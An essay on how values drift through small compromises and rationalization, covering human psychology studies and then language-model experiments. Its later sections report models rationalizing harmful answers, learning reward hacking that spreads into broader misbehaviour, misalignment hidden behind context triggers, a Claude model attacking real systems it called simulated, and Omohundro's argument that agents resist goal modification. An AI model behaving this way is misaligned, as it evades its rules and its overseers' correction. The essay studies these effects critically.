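In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser proposed that people who agree to an easy request become more willing to grant a harder one, which is known as the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1979 study by Foss and Dempsey, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood than people who had not been asked to help.

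*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 37 results of this kind, all involving requests to help or give. On average, the first request raised compliance with the second by 0.44 standard deviations, a respectable effect for social psychology. Direct replications have been less consistent. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that researchers have never again obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's, and that a 2003 replication of the original experiment found the effect in Ukraine but not in Poland. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* also notes inconsistent results for blood donation.

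Bem's self-perception theory explains the foot-in-the-door effect by a change in self-image, which is close to a change in values. People who have said yes once conclude that they are helpful, and they act accordingly. Gamian-Wilk reviews the research in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique* and argues that such changes in self-image may raise compliance. Dolinski (2009) considers his own findings a "serious challenge" to this explanation. Either way, the experiments measure whether people say yes again, and someone may do that because refusing has become awkward.

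For the father, the awkwardness might matter as much as any change in his values. Once he has agreed to two nights away a week, his manager can ask for three. Even if the foot-in-the-door effect did not change his values directly, it would keep him under pressure to accept more than he already has, and in the model, values drift far only if that pressure continues.

### Lies that grow

*The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on a moral slippery slope. Its 55 participants saw photographs of glass jars full of pennies and advised a partner, who was secretly working with the experimenters, on how much money each jar held. The partner supposedly believed an accurate estimate would benefit them both. In one block of 60 trials this was true, which gave the researchers each participant's honest guesses. In another, participants earned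 more and the partner earned less if the partner guessed too high.

Participants exaggerated by about £7 on average in that block, and the exaggeration grew over the trials. It also grew when lying benefited both people, but not when lying benefited the partner at the participant's expense. In a follow-up with 25 people, lies that helped only the participant grew, while lies that helped only the partner started at a similar level but did not grow significantly. Tiredness or a general habit of guessing higher can't easily explain that difference.

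Brain scans of 25 participants showed that the response to self-serving lies weakened in a region that mostly covered the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. The more the response dropped from one lie to the next, the more the size of the following lie tended to increase.

If this is right, people's discomfort fades with repetition, though their values may not have changed. The father may find the tenth goodbye at the airport easier than the first and still think, on reflection, that he ought to be at home. But a person who relies on discomfort to notice compromises will notice fewer of them as that discomfort fades.

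Reeck and Ariely (2025) report a more dramatic pattern in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*. They asked 36 students to judge which side of a box had more dots, and paid them ten times as much for answering "right" as for answering "left", whether or not the answer was correct. By the end, 19 of the students were giving the higher-paying answer every time. On average, these students began their unbroken run at about the 41st of 100 trials, and they answered faster from then on.

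However, the definition of continuous cheating is easy to meet, because it covers only the last tenth of the trials on which the left side had more dots, or about five trials. Someone who lied at random on 80% of such trials, at a constant rate throughout, would lie on all of the last five about a third of the time. Some students may also have worked out that nobody was checking.

Reeck and Ariely describe a 2015 study by Welsh and colleagues that bears more directly on rationalization. People cheated more at the last opportunity when the reward for cheating had risen gradually than when it had jumped to the same final amount. Those whose reward had risen gradually also agreed more with statements excusing such behaviour, and this agreement appeared to explain why they cheated more.

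Escalation is plausible, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to rely on heavily. Dan Ariely is an author of both the penny-jar and the dots experiments, so they are not independent confirmations. An outside neuroscientist told Scientific American (2016) that the brain results needed replication in a larger sample. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports a slight trend towards less dishonesty over the session, although it suggests that a different payment scheme could be the reason. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, which analysed 286 statistical tests from 99 articles, predicts a low rate of replication across the field. Each experiment also took place in a single sitting, so none of them can show whether people later returned to their old standard.

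### After a good deed or a bad one

In other experiments, people who have done something good are more likely to allow themselves something worse afterward (moral licensing), and people who have done something bad are more likely to try to make up for it (moral compensation). Both effects would tend to keep a person's behavior near the same moral level instead of letting small changes accumulate.

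In the classic licensing study, from 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave some participants the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. Those participants were then more likely to express discriminatory attitudes in an imaginary hiring decision, an effect of 0.87 standard deviations. The effect was only 0.15 standard deviations in a replication across many laboratories with more than 3,000 participants. Several other licensing results failed to replicate at all, and in one case people who recalled a good deed then gave more to charity.

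Ferguson and colleagues found an average licensing effect of 0.25 in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating. However, journals prefer positive results. *Licensing via Credentials* reports that correcting for this preference reduced earlier estimates of licensing to 0.18 by one method and to slightly below zero by another.

*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for the mixed record. It pools 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compares those in which someone could see what participants did with those in which nobody could. After correction for missing studies, the licensing effect was 0.51 when others were watching and −0.01 when nobody was. People may behave worse after a good deed because they are relying on the good reputation it gave them, and an anonymous online experiment gives them no such reputation.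 That would make licensing a poor sign of what happens to people's values, though the studies being compared may have differed in other ways that could explain the result.

Compensation matters more for the father, because it works against a downward slide. Across 132 results from 14,443 participants, Ferguson and colleagues found that people who had done, recalled or imagined something bad then did 0.27 standard deviations more good than others. They found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another. Most of these experiments involved one act followed by a different one, whereas participants in Garrett's penny jar study repeated the same lie in the same situation, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict.

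However, people usually have to recognize a lapse before they make up for it. If the father feels bad about the school play, he may take a day off the following week, but if he has persuaded himself that the play didn't matter, he sees nothing to make up for. Rationalization could therefore weaken the response that would otherwise return him to his old standard.

### What could hold a value in place

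The father's sister remembers that he used to turn down evening work, and she may say so. It seems reasonable to expect that people with such witnesses drift less, since openly changing position makes them somewhat less credible. The experiments give little direct support for this. Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies in which the same people saw both acts and studies in which different people did. Rotella's results even suggest that an audience impressed by the first act can make a second, worse act easier. None of these studies tests the effect of a sister who can compare his explanations as well as his acts over several years.

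Written commitments have done badly, at least as a quick remedy for dishonesty. A 2012 paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top instead of the bottom. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, a team that included the original researchers, found no such effect in five new experiments with 4,559 people or in a direct replication with 1,235 (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, 2020). A test with 4,674 participants in 19 laboratories also found no evidence that listing the Ten Commandments makes people cheat less (Association for Psychological Science, *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*). A more recent paper claims that honesty pledges do work, but *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, objects that the paper's analysis departed from the plan the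 researchers had registered in advance.

These experiments tested whether a signature or a reminder changes what people do a few minutes later. A promise that the father wrote down and reread every January might work differently, but the experiments provide no evidence that it would.

A person's other values may also limit how far one value can change. The father can't care much less about his children without disturbing his loyalty to his wife and his idea of himself as a reliable man. Schwartz's theory similarly predicts that opposed values will move in opposite directions. Consistent with this, security gained importance among the youngest people in the Dutch panel while stimulation lost it. But Leijen and colleagues scored each value relative to the person's other values, so when one score rises, others have to fall, which explains some of the apparent trade-off.

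His other values can also shift to fit the new priorities, for instance if he comes to think that being reliable means paying the bills. So the twelve-year correlations suggest that something limits drift in most people, but there is little evidence about what it is.

### The robot that wants to play chess

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced, self-improving AI systems will protect their goals from modification unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. This implies that a sufficiently rational agent would, by itself, tend strongly to return to its earlier values after small revisions.

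Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, describes an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome higher the more the agent wants it. Its example is a robot that wants only to play chess and plays ten games a day. If someone offered to make it enjoy checkers as well, it would predict that it would then play five games of each. The altered robot would be content with that, but the present robot makes the decision, and its utility function counts only chess. Keeping its goals is worth 10 and changing them is worth 5, so it refuses.

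Omohundro allows for exceptions. A system with very little money might accept money to start promoting a company's products, and a system that has lost a war might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In both cases, the bargain serves the system's present goals, and the system knows what it is giving up.

Omohundro's argument shows why an agent would reject a change in its goals, but it assumes that the agent recognizes the change. In silent revision, the change is a side effect of an ordinary decision, so the agent may not notice anything to reject. The father would have refused if someone had asked him to care less about his children, but he was only asked to decide about a school play.

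The agent also has to notice the change in time to correct it. The travelling job was a loss by the father's old priorities but is a gain by his new ones. If he discovers the change only now, he will judge it by the values it produced and may see nothing to repair. Omohundro's own reasoning implies that he should then protect his new priorities against anyone who wants to restore the old ones.

This limits the argument more than it refutes it. Omohundro expects advanced systems to model their own operation and make their goals explicit. A system that did both well would be much better than the father at predicting how a year of small compromises would change it. The argument is weaker for an agent whose values are spread over many habits and feelings that it can't inspect.

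### Records and their readers

A defender of the argument could reply that a reflective agent would know about this weakness and guard against it by writing down its goals, checking them regularly and treating any difference as a warning. The Lund experiments provide indirect evidence that records can influence people, since false records of people's political answers still had some effect on their opinions a week later. An accurate record might pull someone back toward their earlier views in the same way, but the experiments didn't test this.

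But the agent still has to interpret the record. Suppose that on the night of the job offer the father wrote in his diary, "The children come first." A year later he rereads it and agrees with every word, because he now counts earning his salary as putting them first. The robot could have the same problem even with a perfect copy of its instructions. If its instructions are to play chess, and every month it meets a game slightly less like chess and decides that the game is close enough, it can end up playing checkers without ever finding a discrepancy in the file.

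A more precise entry leaves less room for this. If the father had written "never more than two nights away a week", he couldn't easily read it as permission for four. He could still dismiss it as the opinion of a man who had never done the job. Sometimes he would be right to dismiss it, since a rule that suits a three-year-old may be pointless for a fifteen-year-old.

He would do better to record his judgments about particular cases, such as whether a friend with small children should accept a promotion that takes his weekends. A year later, he could judge the same cases again before looking at his old answers. He might explain away the differences too, but he would have to see them first. He could also show both sets of answers to his sister, who has no stake in justifying his job.

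## How language models fit their stated values to their behaviour

The chess-playing robot is imaginary, but researchers have tested real language models with versions of several experiments that psychologists first ran on people. The meaning of the results depends on how a model's output changed, which can happen in two quite different ways.

Training is one way a language model's stated values can come to fit its behaviour. A model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how likely it is to write each possible next word. Training adjusts these weights, which affects every later conversation.

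The other route is the text in the model's context window, which holds the conversation so far and any instructions from the developer. If the conversation contains an essay praising a politician, the model may well describe him more favourably in its next sentence. But the weights don't change, so this effect doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless the software saves notes from the earlier conversation and pastes them into the new one.

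Opening a new conversation returns the model fully to its starting point, so k is 1 in the formula for drift. Training doesn't pull the model back this way unless developers build that in. A lasting change in the standards that guide a model's choices therefore has to come from training or saved notes.

### Trained one way, told another

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, to favour one kind of answer and then asked it for the opposite in written principles. They did this in five settings.

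In the first setting, Howe and Carroll rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, such as how to rob a bank, and later gave it principles in favour of harmlessness. In the other four settings, the model gave advice. Two involved recommending either a safe option or a gamble, and two involved recommending either a reward now or a larger one later. Howe and Carroll tested each choice in both directions, so one model learned to recommend safety and was then given principles in favour of risk, while another had the reverse.

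For each of more than 200 training prompts, the model wrote 16 responses, each with reasoning followed by an answer. In the advice settings, a response scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 if it didn't. For the harmful requests, a second copy of Llama rated how fully the response complied. Howe and Carroll then adjusted the weights to make the best of the 16 responses more likely and the worst less likely, going through the full set of prompts ten times. None of this training used the principles.

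The researchers then tested the model on about 60 new prompts in each setting, this time with the principles in its instructions. As training went on, the model followed the principles less in all five settings, and it increasingly wrote that they supported its choices. The model that had learned to take the safe path wrote that this suited principles that called for risk, and the one that had learned to gamble wrote that gambling suited principles that called for caution.

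In one case, the model should have recommended the option with the greatest long-term benefit under its principles, but it recommended the immediate reward. It appealed to a principle of helpfulness and played down the long-term benefit by saying "I may not even need it in a year". In another case, the model was asked about buying illegal drugs without getting caught. After one round of training on harmful requests, it planned to explain the dangers of drug use. After four rounds, it wrote that the request didn't break the principle of harmlessness because it didn't explicitly promote hate or harm towards anyone, and it planned an overview of dealers and online marketplaces.

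Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (entirely genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated). The average score rose steadily over training across the five settings. One of the researchers also scored 50 examples from one setting, matching Gemini's score exactly on 27 and to within a point on 46. Even when the two agreed, the scores may partly reflect disobedience, because a model that considers a principle and then breaks it can hardly avoid reasoning badly about it.

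The instructions in the advice settings also encouraged rationalization. They asked the model what it wanted to do, then told it to explain how each principle supported that choice and how the choice "actually fulfills" any principle it seemed to break. A person following those instructions would rationalize too. Howe and Carroll therefore tried stricter instructions that simply told the model to apply the principles. The model then obeyed more often, but in most settings it still obeyed less as training went on, and its motivated reasoning still increased. They ran each experiment only once and tested only one family of models.

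Training changed the model in a lasting way, since its new tendency carried over to prompts it hadn't seen. The tendency was narrow, closer to a preference for safe bets than to a value. But the model's reasons didn't cause the change. The father acts, explains himself, and then comes to care less, whereas this model's tendencies had shifted before it had any principles to explain away. It didn't give up those principles either, because they were never its own. Instead, it interpreted the principles it was given in a way that permitted its existing tendencies.

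The model need not have wanted anything for this to happen. Training had made a certain answer likely, and the instructions required some discussion of the principles first. The text most likely to connect the principles to the answer is an argument that they agree, and people have written many such arguments. In 2025, James Chua and colleagues trained models on harmful answers that contained no reasoning. When they switched reasoning on afterwards, the models produced rationalizations of this kind, although that training had neither included nor rewarded them.

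### Rules the model has already learned

The father more closely resembles a model that has learned a set of rules before anything rewards it for breaking them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, built such models by training gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, to follow five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The original model did not have the last two preferences, so they show whether the training worked.

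The models first learned from documents describing the rules, then from sample answers whose reasoning considered the rules, and finally from reinforcement learning in which another model rewarded answers that followed them. By the end, they nearly always chose the listed cheese and the American company. They also gave fewer harmful answers than the original model to harmful requests disguised as maths problems.

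Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering those disguised requests, while still penalising them for answering the same requests in plain form. They gave the original model the same training for comparison. Its rate of harmful answers to disguised requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models with rules had reached 60% by then, and they caught up by 120 steps.

The models differed more in their reasoning. The models with rules preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply. They called a shiv "just a small weapon", for example, and described using stolen credit cards as a "non-lethal crime". The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. It often treated the request as an ordinary optimization problem and gave no justification.

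This resembles the newspaper customer who keeps her principle but reads it more narrowly. Khursheed and colleagues say the models didn't forget their rules. Putting the rules back into the instructions, or starting the model's reasoning with a reminder of them, fell far short of restoring the earlier refusal rate. Such reminders can't help much if the model already has the rule in view and has learned a way round it.

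Turner's story about Alice suggests how this could happen. In his account, reward strengthens whatever a person was thinking beforehand. Khursheed and colleagues' judge evaluated only the final answers, but this kind of reinforcement learning normally adjusts the weights for everything the model wrote before them too. A model that has learned to consult its rules will often reach a rewarded answer by arguing that the rules don't apply, and training then makes that argument more likely. The original model consulted rules less often, so it had less need to argue that they didn't apply. This process doesn't require the model to want to protect an image of itself as a good assistant.

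One possible remedy is to teach a model the reasons behind its rules. Chloe Li and colleagues reported in 2026 that models reinterpret their rules less often when their training explains the values behind them. Khursheed and colleagues compared rules without reasons, rules that bind the model because its constitution assigns them, and rules justified by America's interests. They found little difference in how often the models gave harmful answers or in how they argued. Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded their models for breaking the rules, while Li and colleagues did not, which may explain the disagreement. Another possible explanation is that "America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI" is a weak reason to refuse to describe a weapon.

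The training seems to have created exceptions to particular rules and left much of the rest intact. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded, even when later training rewarded nothing opposed to it. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks. The models with rules learned to cheat on those tasks, but they still cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks unlike the ones in training.

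The model's standard changed so that it no longer covers disguised requests, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to a silent revision. An important difference is that the researchers deliberately rewarded the forbidden behaviour in half of each batch. They also used one small model and trained it on each version of the rules only once. They suggest that similar pressures could be one factor behind recent incidents outside the laboratory. In one of these, a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems while arguing that they were simulated, though nobody has shown that this kind of training caused it.

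### Permission to cheat

Khursheed and colleagues rewarded a kind of cheating called reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They found that a model that learned to hack in training environments Anthropic actually uses also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. This other misbehaviour spread much less when the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable.

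Self-perception is one possible explanation. A model that cheats against its instructions might "conclude" that it is the sort of model that cheats, and then act accordingly. If it has permission, the same act implies nothing about its character, just as missing the library meeting because of the storm implies nothing about the woman's.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-behaved assistant would cheat on a test 5% of the time when cheating is forbidden, and a badly behaved one 50% of the time. Cheating is then evidence that an assistant is badly behaved, because the badly behaved one is ten times as likely to do it. If cheating is allowed and both would do it 90% of the time, it isn't evidence either way.

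A language model learns from text by many kinds of writer, so it can produce the words of a conscientious programmer or of a crook. Training that rewards forbidden cheating strengthens whatever in the weights makes forbidden cheating likely, and some of that probably also makes other bad conduct likely. Training that rewards permitted cheating can strengthen ordinary obedience instead. Neither effect requires the model or anyone else to infer its character from its behaviour, whereas Bem's man with the brown bread infers his taste by observing himself.

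A later result fits this explanation better than self-perception does. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Arun Jose and Julian Stastny found in 2026 that training a model beforehand on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable didn't stop the misbehaviour from spreading once the model learned to hack. If the model judged its own conduct by its beliefs about what is acceptable, those documents should have helped. Documents from an earlier stage of training may not change what the reward strengthens, whereas an instruction present when the model cheats can. But Jose and Stastny call such beliefs shallow, so the documents may not have convinced the model.

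Permission might also hide bad behaviour instead of preventing it. If a model always has permission when it cheats in training, it may learn to misbehave only when its instructions contain similar permission. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide broad misbehaviour behind triggers in the context, so a test without the trigger would miss it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' result is about values, in the sense of conduct across many situations. If the misbehaviour appears in coding, conversation and elsewhere, training has changed something broader than a habit of passing tests, and permission has reduced or confined that change. The model's explanations of its conduct may not have contributed to either the change or the effect of permission.

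### An essay about Putin

The experiments on conversation do not change the model's weights. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues ran an induced-compliance experiment on GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked it to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution as a control, and then to rate Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic record and vision on seven-point scales. Before the ratings, they told the model that this was an unrelated task and that it should disregard the essay and give its "true perceptions".

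The first study included 50 conversations for each kind of essay. GPT-4o rated Putin much more favourably after praising him than after the control essay (Cohen's d = 2.16), and much less favourably after criticising him (d = 1.80).

The second study, with 900 conversations, added the classic manipulation of whether the subject has a choice. In half the conversations, the researchers told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but that they had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful. The ratings below are in standard deviations from the overall average.

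| | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| After an essay for Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| After the control essay | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| After an essay against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with writing the control essay, praising Putin raised GPT-4o's rating of him by 0.95 without a choice and by 1.24 with one. Criticising him lowered it by 0.81 without a choice and by 1.09 with one. Offering a choice therefore increased the shift by about a third in each direction. To check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it had a choice, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate them. Adjusting for essay quality hardly changed the results.

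The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has "some functional analog" of a human sense of self, because the effect of choice in people seems to require a self that chooses. They don't claim that the model is conscious or feels discomfort.

They also describe the effects as enormous by human standards, which is less impressive than it sounds. The standard deviation used to calculate Cohen's d is likely to be much smaller when one model answers the same questions repeatedly than in human experiments, where it comes from many people who disagree with one another. A modest shift on a seven-point scale can therefore produce a very large d.

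Jamie Cummins and colleagues objected in a published letter that these are context-window effects. A model predicts the next text from the preceding text, so favourable text leads to more favourable text, with no dissonance involved. Lehr and colleagues had already considered this explanation and accepted that it might account for the shift seen when the model had no choice about what to write, which by the figures above is about three quarters of the total shift. They argued that it couldn't explain the rest, because the favourable essay is in the context window whether or not the model chose to write it. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), they add that they only claimed the model mimics dissonance, and they offer new data that they say invalidate the critics' claim about the evidence.

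The researchers' argument about choice rules out only a crude version of the objection, because the offer of a choice is also part of the text GPT-4o responds to. It makes the conversation look like the work of a writer who could have refused to praise Putin but did so anyway, rather than one who followed an order. In the books and web pages from which GPT-4o learned, people who volunteer praise probably go on to express warmer opinions than people who were told to give it. A good predictor of text would pick up that pattern without having a self. The request for a particular essay may also have indicated what the researchers wanted to hear, and telling GPT-4o to disregard it might not have removed its influence.

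The replication by 39 laboratories also complicates the comparison with people, because freedom to refuse made no detectable difference to students' attitudes. GPT-4o therefore behaves more like the people described in older psychology textbooks than like the students tested most recently. This may be because it learned from those textbooks, or from text influenced by them, and the researchers who tested it modelled their wording on the experiments the textbooks describe.

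The experiment showed a change only in GPT-4o's next answers within the same conversation. In a new conversation, GPT-4o would have given its old opinion of Putin. In a person, a view that lasted for only one conversation would hardly count as an attitude. The first study ran in October 2024, and its findings about GPT-4o may not hold for later models.

### Answers shown as the model's own

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that a model's response to a text depends on who wrote it, at least for factual questions. In those cases, the model isn't merely continuing in the spirit of whatever it has just read.

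The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. It chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy, and then gave a final answer. In some trials its first answer was visible when it made the final choice. In the others, the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. When its first answer was shown and the adviser's answer was blanked out, it never changed its answer. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points on average, although that answer contained no new information about the city.

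This experiment can't be done with people, because researchers can't make a person choose and then remove all trace of the choice. It also avoids Chen and Risen's objection to the free-choice experiments. The first choice reveals something about what the model already favoured, but this is equally true whether or not the researchers then hide the choice from the model, so the difference between the two conditions must come from seeing the choice.

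Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. Gemma switched away from that answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden.

They also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that Gemma was copying the answer without rereading the question. To test this, they asked it which of two numbers was even and showed it a wrong answer as if it were Gemma's own. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real one, so it was evidently still reading the question. The second was that text in the context window outweighed knowledge stored in the weights. But the bias was about as large when the cities were fictitious and all the latitudes were in the context window too.

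Kumaran and colleagues attribute the result to a drive for self-consistency. That may describe the behaviour correctly, but the behaviour needn't involve a concept of self. Models learn from a vast number of conversations in which speakers don't usually contradict themselves without a reason but often disagree with each other. A model that has learned this pattern will stick to an answer given in its own turn but have no such tendency with an answer given in someone else's.

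Nor was Gemma stubborn in general. It gave opposing advice far too much weight. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should become

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 0.37, and Gemma would switch. Gemma gave in to contradiction too easily, whereas a person defending a self-image would be expected to resist it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training models to please users may have made them too deferential.

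GPT-4o, the larger Gemma 3 27B and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, also held on to their earlier answers when those answers were visible. A small DeepSeek model ignored the advice, so the researchers couldn't analyse it further. These results show how a model's earlier words shape its next ones, but the questions were about facts such as the latitude of cities and didn't involve values.

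### Contradictory identities

Some of the conversations tested in 2026 asked models about themselves. A researcher took descriptions of what a model is from an earlier paper, *The Artificial Self*. These descriptions identify the model with, for example, its weights, its character, the current conversation, or all the copies running at once. Each description also had a version with planted contradictions. One version told the model that its character stays the same across conversations and also that it doesn't extend beyond the current one.

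In each trial, a model received one description in its system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation. The model then rated, on a five-point scale, how much it would like to switch to each of seven descriptions, including its own. The experiment consisted of 4,200 trials across GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.3.

On average, the models preferred every coherent description to its contradictory counterpart. But when the system prompt contained a contradictory description, that description received the highest average rating across the five models in 36 of 48 combinations of descriptions, and the second highest in the other 12.

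Most of this effect came from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which preferred the description they had been given in every combination. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions. Grok found contradictions in other descriptions but overlooked those in its own, which it once praised as having "no contradictions". GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models favoured the description in their prompt less strongly, though they too rated a contradictory description higher when it was their own.

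Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions and often rejected the description it had been given, but it sometimes explained the contradictions away. In one trial it wrote that they "actually feel productive" because they mirrored real uncertainties. In others it decided that somebody had inserted them as a test, set them aside, and endorsed the rest of the description.

The second explanation was true, since the researcher had planted them. Opus 4.6's generosity looks like rationalization because the researcher found no case in which it was as generous to a description that wasn't its own. Schwitzgebel and Ellis ask whether the newspaper customer would have accepted the excuse without the preference. That question can seldom be answered for people, but it can be answered here because the same model can judge the same description with and without a stake in it. The model judged more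 leniently when it had a stake.

Instruction-following can explain much of this. Developers train models to follow instructions, including system prompts, so a model told "you are this conversation" may rate that description highly because it is doing as it was told. That would fit GPT-4o and Grok, which often treated the given description as the correct baseline. It fits Opus 4.6 less well, because in some trials Opus recognised part of the text as planted and still found a way to keep the rest. However, the analysis had no error bars, and the examples of reasoning came from a search through the transcripts, so they don't show how often each kind of excuse occurred.

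The model's report about itself changed from one trial to the next. A model given a different description will usually defend that one, or at least view it more favourably. When the system prompt contained only the model's name and the words "an AI assistant", the models again rated each coherent description above its contradictory version. GPT-5.2 rated that plain description highest.

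## How far to trust what annotators and AI systems say they value

Developers train AI models on what people say they prefer, and developers or users then ask the trained models what they value. Both kinds of self-report need checking, because people can misreport their own choices without knowing it, and a model's description of itself can depend on its system prompt.

In preference training, paid workers called annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to score answers. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score higher.

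### Annotators who missed the switch

Preference training works best if annotators would make the same choice on another day. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a version of the card trick from Lund to test how firmly annotators hold their choices.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and had each compare 20 pairs of answers. For ten of the pairs, Wu then showed them one answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a written reason. On four of those ten pages, the answer shown was the one the person had rejected.

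The 50 participants objected to 18 of the 200 switches and missed the other 91%, and 39 of them missed all four of theirs. One question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

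The 91% measures how often people let a switch pass, which is probably more often than they believed the switched answer was their own. The written reasons fitted the switched answer in 21% of cases and the answer the person had chosen in 34.5%. In the latter cases, people may have been writing from memory without reading the page closely. Most of the remaining reasons were too vague to match to either answer. Nine people never objected during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

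The experiment also doesn't show that 91% of preference data is wrong. Wu made the switches after people had clicked, and an ordinary platform would have recorded the original click. Annotators also often have both answers in view throughout and don't have to explain their choices. But the experiment suggests that asking annotators to justify their choices is a poor way to check the labels, since people can justify the opposite choice just as readily.

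Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is a more direct sign that the labels are unreliable. But this is disagreement between different people. Wu didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so the study doesn't measure how often one person's preference changes.

### What reversed labels do to a reward model

To test how much wrong labels matter, Wu took 160,800 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, reversed some of the labels at random, and trained two small reward models on the result. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. For the larger model, halving the gap took about 33%. Accuracy, the usual measure of quality, changed little. It is the share of new pairs that the reward model ranks as the annotators did.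 The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 with 30% reversed.

In the standard method, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The gap should be

ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

If someone reverses 20% of the labels at random, A now wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the comparisons, and the gap becomes

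ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75

The gap has almost halved, but A is still ahead, so accuracy is unchanged. In principle, the ranking disappears only when half of the labels are wrong. Losing half of the signal is therefore less serious than it sounds, at least when the errors are random.

Labeling errors do more harm when they cluster on close calls. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest, the signal nearly vanished, but reversing the clearest 30% left most of it intact. The Lund experiments suggest that people are also easiest to mislead on close calls, since participants accepted false answers on questions they had been less sure about.

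Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more answers there were to choose from, the higher each model scored its own pick. This was true even of the model trained with half of its labels reversed, whose picks were no better than random ones. Those poor picks were expected, since reversing half the labels leaves nothing to learn from them. But a developer who saw only the rising scores would not have known the picks were poor. Taking the highest-scoring of many options raises the top score even when the scores don't track quality, which is also why the father's best of ten worthless reasons looked good.

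All of this evidence comes from one author, 50 participants and two small reward models. Wu chose how many labels to reverse, so the percentages are not estimates of how many labels are wrong in practice.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Some developers use language models as annotators, which would solve the problem if models kept better track of their choices. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two answers and explain why. In the next message, Wu attributed the opposite choice to the model and asked it to elaborate.

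Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

But the models' earlier choice and reasoning were still in the context window, whereas people in the card trick have only their memory. Wu therefore ran another version in which the models first replied with only a letter and no reasoning. Four models accepted the false claim much more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though the letter was still in its context window and contradicted the claim. Six models still rejected nearly every false claim. Wu suggests that some models compare the claim with the wording of their earlier reasons, while others go back to the two answers.

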